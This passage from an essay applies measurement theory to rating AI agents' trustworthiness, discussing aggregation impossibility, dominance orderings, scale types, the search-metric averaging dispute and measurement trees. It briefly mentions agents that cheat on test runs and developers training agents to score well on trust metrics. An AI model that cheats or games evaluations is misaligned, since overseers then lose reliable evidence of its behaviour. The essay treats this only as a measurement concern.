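Another option is to restrict the scores the rule must handle. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that the facts about an alternative determine its scores, so a rule need not cover scores the alternative could not have. Similarly, an agent's failure rate is a fact about that version of the agent. Hedden and Nebel reply that we may not know the facts in advance and need a rule that works whatever they turn out to be. They also show that the impossibility arises even for one fixed set of facts, if the alternatives are varied enough and the ranking depends only on their scores.

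The ranking may also depend on more than the scores. The philosopher Michael Morreau suggests that simplicity might deserve more weight in judging theories in physics than in ecology. Similarly, privacy might deserve more weight for a medical agent than for one that writes games. Hedden and Nebel suspect such cases show that we haven't yet found the basic dimensions. A simpler reply for agents is that trustworthiness is relative to a task, so a buyer can set the weights for one task and compare agents only on that task.

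### Real changes and changes of unit

Hedden and Nebel themselves reject informational invariance. Their reason recalls Luce and Suppes's example of a cube whose side can go from 4 to 12 either because someone converts yards to feet or because the cube grows. A ranking should not depend on the unit, but it may depend on the cube's size. A rule that receives only numbers can't distinguish the two cases, so a condition meant to cover changes of unit also covers real changes.

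Hedden and Nebel therefore replace the numbers with the amounts they represent, such as 5 kilograms instead of 5. Changing the unit doesn't change the amount, so no invariance condition is needed to ensure this. The equivalent of Khmelnitskaya's condition would require the ranking to stay the same after certain real changes in the agents, which is much harder to justify. Some philosophers might defend it, for example by arguing that nobody could detect such changes if every amount changed together, but Hedden and Nebel consider those arguments contentious. Without the condition, many rules for combining the dimensions become possible.

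We can test this answer on the buyer's three facts.

| | Failure rate | Resistance to manipulation | Expert's rating of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 2% | 140 | Good |
| Agent Y | 1% | 130 | Fair |

The theorem doesn't strictly apply, because a failure rate is on an absolute scale, which is not one of the seven types, but the same problem arises. Suppose the two agents had the same honesty rating and a rule ranked X higher. Dividing all the resistance scores by 1,000 is a permissible change, so informational invariance would require the rule to rank X higher even if its lead were only 0.01 points. By continuity, X would be at least as good as Y with no lead, so its doubled failure rate would not count against it. If the rule ranked Y higher instead, it would still have to do so if X's lead were 10,000 points. Hedden and Nebel can reply that an agent with a lead of 0.01 points is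 a different agent from X, and a rule may rank it differently.

We can adapt their toy rule for combining the three types of scale to this case. The buyer chooses one percentage point as the unit for failure rate and the 20-point gap between two reference models as the unit for resistance. The buyer also gives the honesty ratings poor, fair, good and excellent the values 0, 1, 3 and 4. Compared with Y, agent X loses 1 for its failure rate, gains 0.5 for resistance (a 10-point lead divided by 20) and gains 2 for honesty. X therefore ranks higher, with a total lead of 1.5. Doubling all the resistance scores would double both X's resistance lead and the reference gap, so X would still gain 0.5.

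But the buyer could have given the four ratings the values 0, 1, 1.2 and 4. X would then gain only 0.2 for honesty, and Y would lead by 0.3. Both sets fit the expert's ratings equally well.

Hedden and Nebel therefore show that a rule can combine the three dimensions without ignoring any of them, but they don't say which rule is right or claim that their toy rule suits any particular concept. To justify a set of values, the buyer would have to decide how many extra failures they would accept for an improvement from fair to good. They can do this if the expert has described what fair and good agents do, but not if the expert has only ranked the agents, because then there are no levels to value.

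### Ranking without exact weights

Some methods avoid such choices by ranking only the pairs that the evidence settles. The simplest is dominance, which ranks one agent above another only if it is better on some dimensions and no worse on the rest. D'Ambrosio and Hedden report a theorem by John Weymark that, when dimensions are ordinal and not comparable, dominance is the only rule that meets five conditions. The rule must be transitive, work for all possible scores, rank two agents without regard to any third, treat every dimension alike, and rank an agent higher whenever it dominates another. D'Ambrosio and Hedden point out that fairness requires treating voters alike, but not dimensions. Dominance is therefore often too cautious. It doesn't rank an agent above its rival if the agent is much better on nine dimensions but slightly worse on a trivial tenth.

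Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, rank more pairs by using whatever information each measure provides. They designed the method for programs that sort items into categories, but nothing in it is specific to such programs. It uses the order of the possible results and, where the scale allows, which differences between results are larger. One system ranks above another if its expected utility is at least as high for every utility function consistent with this information, and higher for at least one.

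For example, suppose one agent succeeds in 90% of runs on one task and 50% on another, while a second agent succeeds in 60% on both. An expert rates both agents "good" on both tasks, and the tasks matter equally. Neither agent dominates the other. But if differences in success rate can be compared across tasks, the first agent's 30-point lead outweighs its 10-point deficit, so it ranks higher. If the expert had rated the first agent only "fair" on one task, the method would leave the pair unranked, because the step from fair to good could be worth more than any difference in success rate.

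Jansen and colleagues also let a tester set a minimum value for each step, which allows the method to rank more pairs. A statistical test then checks whether the result could be due to the choice of data sets. In *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues propose using this ordering instead of plain dominance to identify the best systems. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* applies the same approach to writing by language models, where automatic measures are cardinal but human judgements are ordinal.

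Another approach keeps a separate partial order for each task. Rodemann and Blocher (2024), in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, compared three algorithms for training neural networks on eight problems, judging them by speed and final error. They then looked for the most typical and most unusual of the eight partial orders instead of averaging them. The most unusual came from the problem of training a model on *War and Peace*, on which the most basic algorithm beat two enhanced versions of it. Someone testing agents could use this method to find tasks on which agents rank unusually, which an average would hide.

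A buyer who can give only a range for each weight can look for rankings that hold throughout those ranges. D'Ambrosio and Hedden apply a similar idea to ordinary language. In their view, "Suzy is healthier than Bill" is determinately true if it is true under every admissible way of combining the dimensions of health.

Suppose three agents have these pass rates, in per cent:

| | Security | Honesty | Reliability |
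|---|---|---|---|
| Agent D | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| Agent E | 70 | 85 | 75 |
| Agent F | 68 | 95 | 85 |

No agent matches or beats another on every dimension, so their ranking depends on the weights. The buyer gives security a weight between 0.3 and 0.5, honesty a weight between 0.2 and 0.4, and reliability the rest. The difference between two agents' weighted sums is linear in the weights, so if one agent leads at all four combinations of the highest and lowest security and honesty weights, it leads everywhere in between.

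| Weights for security, honesty and reliability | Agent D | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 78.0 | 75.5 | 81.9 |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 80.0 | 77.5 | 83.9 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 82.0 | 74.5 | 78.5 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 84.0 | 76.5 | 80.5 |

Agents D and F both beat E under every weighting in the range, so the buyer can discard E. D ranks above F if the weight on security is more than about 0.41, and below F otherwise. The buyer doesn't need to decide how to split the remaining weight between honesty and reliability, because D trails F by 15 points on both.

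The same method works for values given to ordinal ratings. With the buyer's other choices fixed, agent X ranks above agent Y if an improvement from fair to good is worth more than half a percentage point of failure. A buyer who is sure it is worth at least one percentage point can choose X without deciding on an exact value.

### Is an incomplete ranking a defect?

A buyer must choose an agent, and an incomplete ranking may not identify one. *Beyond Arrow* recommends looking for a system that beats every other by majority vote or, if there isn't one, the smallest group whose members all beat every system outside it. Across 80 data sets, majority voting gave a full ranking for 40, a winner but no full ranking for another 21, and a shortlist for 18 of the remaining 19. The buyer can choose from a shortlist according to their priorities.

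Philosophers disagree about what it means when a ranking leaves out a pair. Some would say that neither agent D nor agent F is at least as trustworthy as the other. D'Ambrosio and Hedden are more sympathetic to the view that one of them is, but "trustworthy" is too vague to determine which. Suppose a developer releases a long series of versions of D, each very slightly more secure than the last. The first is clearly less trustworthy than F and the last clearly more so, yet no single improvement seems to take D from less trustworthy than F to more. Vague words like "tall" typically have such blurred boundaries. On either view, a tester who announces that D is more trustworthy than F, without saying how much security matters, claims more than the evidence supports.

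An incomplete ranking is sometimes defective, and a better method could rank more pairs of agents. Under plain dominance, a developer can keep a poor agent from being ranked below any other by making it the best at one trivial thing. The ranking also omits useful information if it uses only the order of success rates and ignores the size of the differences, or if the buyer has clear priorities that the tester never asked about.

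However, completing the ranking can make it less accurate when users have different priorities. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, argue that a single ranking based on one quality score can systematically misrepresent users who want different things from a model. They propose choosing the top k models so that, for any model left out, only a small share of users, on the order of 1/k, prefer it to every model on the list. This gives users with unusual needs a better chance of finding a suitable model near the top. For agents D and F, a tester can report that F is better if security has a weight below about 0.41, and let each buyer apply that condition.

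## Does the scale type matter in practice?

Patients in hospital often rate their pain from 1 to 10, and their doctors choose medicines partly by the answer. Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, uses this example to explain ordinal scales. A patient who goes from 8 to 4 is in less pain, but not necessarily half as much. The ratings are still useful. Similarly, a lender needs to know how often borrowers with a credit score of 700 fail to repay, and equal intervals between scores wouldn't help with that.

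A defender of trust scores can make the same argument. If agents with higher scores do less harm, a company that picks agents by score will suffer less harm than one that waits for somebody to verify the axioms. Strict rules about scales would also rule out nearly every average in AI evaluation, even those that people use only to decide which agents need a closer look.

### Football numbers

Stevens matched each type of scale with the statistics he thought it allowed. Medians need an ordinal scale, for example, and means need an interval scale. In 1953 the psychologist Frederic Lord answered with a parable about the numbers on football players' shirts. These numbers only identify the players, so by Stevens's rules nobody should average them. A statistician in the story averages them anyway and explains that numbers behave the same way wherever they came from.

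Paul Velleman and Leland Wilkinson took a similar position in 1993. They argued that any operation is admissible once we are working with numbers, according to *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr, 2021). This view is appealing because arithmetic can be informative even on numbers used as labels. Suppose a tester numbers 200 runs in order, and the runs that an agent failed have an average number of 40. Someone looking up a transcript uses the run numbers only as labels. But the average would be about 100 if the failures were spread evenly, so the tester has learned that the agent failed mostly in the early runs, perhaps because of a fault in the test environment.

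The average is informative here because the run numbers also record when each run took place. Lord's example works for a similar reason. Ferrante and his co-authors, in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (2022), describe a reply by Annemarie Zand Scholten and Denny Borsboom, who argue that the statistician used the average to learn whether somebody had tampered with the machine that gave out the shirt numbers, and learned nothing about the players. The machine's bias can be on an interval scale even though the shirt numbers are only names.

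Ernest Adams and two colleagues correctly argued in 1965 that a statistic is appropriate or inappropriate only relative to the statement someone makes with it. Jeff Sauro and James Lewis, who support Lord's view for ordinal data, similarly say in a recent textbook that researchers may run any test they like on ratings but shouldn't then claim that one effect is twice as big as another. This advice is still a little too permissive, because renumbering ordinal tiers can reverse which of two agents has the higher average.

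### Calibration and axioms

Some philosophers think that measurement depends more on theory and calibration than on axioms. *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) notes that the founders of measurement theory treated measurement as assigning numbers or constructing scales, and neglected accuracy, error, uncertainty and calibration. On the newer, model-based view that Tal describes, scientists model how an instrument works and use the model to interpret its readings.

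Temperature shows how measurement can succeed without secure foundations. Scientists needed a reliable thermometer to test theories of temperature, but they also needed a theory of temperature to tell whether a thermometer was reliable. Hasok Chang's history, which Tal draws on, describes how they gradually solved this problem. They started with people's rough sense of hot and cold to develop the first instruments, then used the instruments to correct that sense, and better theories led to better instruments. In the mid-nineteenth century, they adopted the expansion of air as a standard, relying on detailed experiments that compared how reproducible different thermometers' readings were.

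Testers could calibrate a test by running it on agents with known faults. Suppose a developer builds an agent that cheats in 5% of runs, and a judge model reports 2.5%. If the judge misses half of every agent's cheating, its figures still put the agents in the right order and keep the right ratios between them. Calibration would therefore reveal an error that no check of the scale type would.

Calibration requires a known value for comparison. A developer can build an agent with a cheating rate of 5%, but nobody knows how to build one with a trustworthiness of exactly 80. Tal doubts that well-being questionnaires can improve the way thermometers did, partly because ethical judgements help determine what well-being is. Ethical judgements also help determine what trustworthiness is. For example, someone has to judge whether a needless refusal is a failure.

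Joel Michell criticises the representational theory for a different reason. *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997) separates showing that an attribute is a quantity from building an instrument to measure it. *Representational measurement theory: Is its number up?* (2021) argues that the theory began as a solution to a problem of nineteenth-century mathematicians, who wanted their subject to be independent of its uses in science. Stevens later used the idea that measurement is a kind of numerical coding to present psychology as a quantitative science. Michell holds that measurement discovers the ratio between a magnitude and a unit, and that this ratio exists before anyone assigns a number.

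If Michell is right, a score can measure trustworthiness only if trustworthiness comes in amounts that have ratios to one another. Defenders of trust scores would then have to show that it does, which is harder than showing that the scores put agents in the right order.

In *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, Rizza (2025) defends measurement theory against Tal and two other philosophers. Rizza accepts that the theory isn't a complete account of measurement, since it doesn't cover calibration or error. In Rizza's view, the theory's purpose is to encode observations in symbols from which someone else can recover them. For example, a sender can report the positions of three islands as a string of 35 zeros and ones. The receiver arranges the string into five rows of seven and finds the islands where the ones are. Unlike a representation, such a code doesn't have to mirror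 the structure of what it describes. Rizza also points out that measurement values don't have to be numbers.

We can judge a trust score by the same standard. A buyer who sees only an *AgentAudit* composite of 85.5 can't tell whether the agent failed completely at alignment, whereas a list of five pass rates would show how often it failed on each property.

Rizza's defence and the model-based view are compatible. The axioms determine which comparisons a set of numbers could support, and calibration shows whether the numbers are accurate.

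### A dispute about search engines

Researchers who evaluate search engines have argued about scale types more concretely than anyone in AI safety. They run a set of queries, mark each result as relevant or irrelevant, and use a metric to score each list of results. One common metric is reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result, or 0 if there is none. In 2017 Norbert Fuhr argued that researchers should not average reciprocal ranks, because the score falls by 0.5 when the first relevant result moves from first place to second, and also by 0.5 when the list goes from having its first relevant result in second place to having none at all.

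Ferrante and colleagues proposed a remedy that makes a metric's scores equally spaced. They listed every possible pattern of relevant and irrelevant results for lists of a given length, calculated the metric's score for each pattern, and replaced each distinct score with its position in the ordered list of scores. The table shows the effect on reciprocal rank for lists of ten results, with the new scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

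| First relevant result | Reciprocal rank | Remapped score |
|---|---|---|
| 1st place | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd place | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 5th place | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 10th place | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

The choice of score can reverse a comparison. Suppose one search engine ranks the first relevant result first for one query and fifth for another, while a second engine ranks it second for both. The first engine has the higher average reciprocal rank (0.6 against 0.5), but the second has the higher average remapped score (0.9 against 0.8).

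Ferrante and colleagues tested the remapping on three collections from TREC, a long-running US series of search evaluations. Each collection had 50 queries and results from 72 to 129 systems. They ranked the systems by average score before and after the remapping, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Tau was always 1 for precision, the share of results that are relevant, because precision scores are already equally spaced when all lists have the same length. Tau for reciprocal rank was 0.92 to 0.94 with lists of five results, but 0.67 to 0.80 with lists of thirty. A tau of 0.67 means that about one in six pairs of systems changed order.

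The remapping also made the differences between some pairs of systems statistically significant and others no longer significant. On average, the number of pairs that changed was 25% of the number that differed significantly under the original metrics, though this varied a good deal between statistical tests.

Some of the disagreement between metrics came from averaging across queries, not from unequal spacing. For a single query and lists of the same length, precision ranks systems in the same order as recall, the share of all relevant documents that a system finds, because both depend only on how many relevant documents are in the list. But when Ferrante and colleagues averaged over 50 queries with lists of 30 results, Kendall's tau between the two metrics was only 0.79 to 0.89, because recall divides by the number of relevant documents that exist, which differs from query to query. Scoring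 agents by the share of planted security flaws they found would create the same problem. One flaw would count for 50% in a program with two flaws and for 5% in a program with twenty.

### Moffat's reply

Moffat answered that researchers may average any metric if they have an outside reason for its values. His main example is a university that pays its four ranks of professor $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. The ranks are ordinal and the steps between salaries are unequal, but the average salary is still meaningful. Moffat then imagines a search company whose market research shows that users would pay 1 cent for a list whose top relevant result is ranked first, half a cent if it is ranked second, a third of a cent if it is ranked third, and so on. The average reciprocal rank is then the average income per query in cents.

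On this view, remapping is harmful because it makes a drop from 99th place to 100th count as much as a drop from first to second, which few users would accept.

Ferrante and colleagues replied that Moffat had confused a plausible score with a meaningful statement. A good reason for choosing certain numbers doesn't guarantee that a statement about them is meaningful in the technical sense. They also insisted that an interval scale must have equally spaced values, which they derived from solvability, the condition that the set of objects supplies the steps the theory needs. They concluded that even the professors' salaries are not on an interval scale and have no legitimate average.

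*Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data* (Moffat, 2023) turned this conclusion into a quiz. One question asks for the average salary of eight professors at the imagined university. Moffat's answer is $812.50, but Nicola Ferro told him that computing an average isn't appropriate. As Moffat understands Ferro's rule, the average would be legitimate if the university introduced bonuses that made salaries of $800, $900 and $950 possible, even if no professor received one. Moffat adds that most search metrics have a real zero, the score for a list with nothing useful in it, so their scores are on a ratio scale once a researcher has justified the metric. The dispute had already affected peer review, as the organisers of a 2023 conference had asked senior reviewers to check papers against guidelines that included the disputed objection to averaging reciprocal rank.

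Moffat is right about the spacing. Solvability concerns which objects exist, and a quantity doesn't disappear when some objects are missing. Three rods of 1, 2 and 4 centimetres have an average length of 2.33 centimetres, although there is no rod of 3 centimetres. Remapping makes the numbers equally spaced, but the steps in usefulness may still be unequal. The changes that Ferrante and colleagues found therefore show that many conclusions depend on how much users value each position, without proving that the original results were wrong.

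That is also the weak point in Moffat's position. Dollars are a unit of money whatever the professors' ranks, but he imagined the market research that sets the prices for search results. A researcher who accepts those prices because they seem plausible is assuming that they reflect what the results are worth. Moffat asks researchers to justify their choice of metric, preferably from how users behave, but two plausible choices can rank the same systems differently.

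An outside unit, such as minutes of staff time, could settle similar questions about agents. Suppose a developer measures how long staff take to correct a result in each of *AgentAudit*'s tiers and finds 60 minutes for a near-failure, 20 for a significant deviation, 5 for a minor one and none for an optimal result. An agent that is optimal at planning but shows a significant deviation in selecting tools then needs an average of 10 minutes of correction per module. An agent with a minor deviation in both needs 5. The second agent is better for this developer, and the comparison doesn't depend on the tiers being equally spaced.

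### What decisions about agents require

Choosing the better of two agents and applying a threshold both use only the order of the scores. Somebody still has to justify the threshold, and the useful evidence is how much harm agents scoring just above and just below it have caused. Equal intervals between scores wouldn't justify the threshold.

A claim that the gap between two agents has halved requires a reason to choose one scale over another. Suppose one agent's failure rate falls from 8% to 3% over a year and another's falls from 4% to 1%. The gap has halved in percentage points, from 4 to 2, but in log-odds it has grown by about half, from 0.74 to 1.12. A company that loses the same amount from every failure can reasonably use percentage points, because the gap now costs it half as much. If the original figures were trust scores whose points had no such fixed value, they would not support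 the claim.

Tracking progress raises the same problem. If the best agent's score rises from 40 to 50 to 60 over two years, progress looks steady. Progress would seem to speed up if the scores were squared and slow down if their square roots were taken. An ordinal score shows only that the best agent improved each year. Even that is uncertain if the tests or their weights have changed, so testers should keep one old agent unchanged and retest it every year.

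To weigh safety against cost, a buyer needs both in the same unit. Suppose one agent costs $1.00 per task and makes a serious error in 0.5% of tasks, while another costs $0.20 per task and makes a serious error in 1% of tasks. If each error costs $500, the first agent costs $3.50 per task in total and the second $5.20. If each error costs $100, the totals are $1.50 and $1.20, so the second agent is the better buy. A buyer who knew only that the agents scored 80 and 60 for safety could not make this choice.

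| Claim | Scale it needs | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| "A is safer than B for this task" | Ordinal | Tests in which A does at least as well in every situation that matters, and better in some by more than chance |
| "A passes the threshold" | Ordinal | Records showing that agents above the threshold cause acceptably little harm |
| "The gap between A and B has halved" | Interval | A unit with its own meaning, such as failures per 1,000 tasks, or data that satisfy the cancellation axioms |
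| "Agents improved as much this year as last year" | Interval | The same, with identical tests and scoring in both years |
| "A fails half as often as B" | Absolute | Counts of failures from enough runs on the same mix of tasks |
| "A is twice as trustworthy as B" | Ratio | A way of combining agents that behaves like laying rods end to end, or an equivalent |
| "B's low price makes up for its lower safety" | A shared unit for harm and price | Failure rates in the buyer's own use, and the cost of each kind of failure |
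| "Agents that score 80 cause fewer incidents than agents that score 60" | None | Records of incidents for agents with each score |

### When a score predicts an outcome

The last claim in the table needs no particular scale because it treats scores as labels. Suppose a company keeps records of the agents it has used and finds these error rates:

| Trust score | Serious errors per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|
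| Below 50 | 9 |
| 50 to 69 | 4 |
| 70 to 89 | 4 |
| 90 or above | 1 |

The company now has good reason to pay more for an agent that scores 60 instead of 40, or 95 instead of 80, but not for one that scores 80 instead of 60. It compares error rates, which have their own scale, and uses the trust score only to find the right row. Squaring every score, or replacing the scores with letters or colours, would change the row labels but none of the predictions.

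If the company puts the score into a formula instead, the spacing between scores matters again, but the company can test it against its records. A straight line from 9 errors at a score of 40 to 1 error at a score of 95 predicts about 6 errors at a score of 60. The records show 4, so the company should use a curve. It can do this without deciding whether trustworthiness itself has equal intervals.

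This is the best answer to the demand for axioms, but it has limits. The records cover one outcome, so an agent with few serious errors might still leak private data. They also describe agents the company used in the past, so if developers start training agents to score well, a score of 95 may no longer predict one error per 1,000 tasks. The company can't have useful records of disasters that have never happened, which may be the harms it most wants to avoid.

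A trust score also needs such records before anyone can defend it this way. *AgentAudit* tested five models on simulated tasks, so its results don't show how much harm an agent with a score of 80 would do in real use.

### Showing how a score arises

Testers can also publish the parts of a score along with the total. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, proposes a format for this called a measurement tree. The leaves of a tree are individual observations, such as one user's answer to one question. Each higher node summarises the nodes below it by a stated rule, such as the mean or the maximum. A summary can also be a category or text, so a tree can show an expert's rating of "good" beside a failure rate without converting either.

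Greenberg and colleagues prove that trees with the same structure and rules can be partially ordered if the possible results at each node are ordered. One tree ranks at or below another only if its result at every node ranks at or below the other tree's result at that node. This resembles dominance, but it also takes the intermediate summaries into account.

A pilot used trees to describe three AI systems: a travel planner, a meal planner and a system that summarised television programmes without spoilers. The data came from 196 expert-annotated sessions and from questionnaires completed by 19 ordinary users and 51 red teamers, who tried to make the systems fail. Risk scores ran from 0 to 10, and each system's overall score was the highest of its scores in scripted tests, red teaming and field tests with ordinary users.

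The meal planner had the highest overall risk, 6.30. This figure came from the scripted tests, which had small samples, while red teaming gave 3.39 and field testing 2.80. If the researchers had used the mean at the top of the tree instead of the maximum, the figure would have been 4.16. The television summariser had a lower overall risk (4.29) but did worse than the meal planner in field testing (4.29 against 2.80) and better in scripted tests (2.29 against 6.30). The partial order would therefore leave these two systems unranked even if they had done the same task.

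Trees still depend on assumptions about scales. The pilot converted questionnaire answers to numbers from 0 to 10 and averaged many of them, which assumes equal intervals between answers. But a reader who doubts an average can look at the results below it in the tree. Greenberg and colleagues did not rank the three systems because the trees don't yet include estimates of uncertainty. They used the trees to find recurring problems, such as unnatural dialogue and superfluous content.
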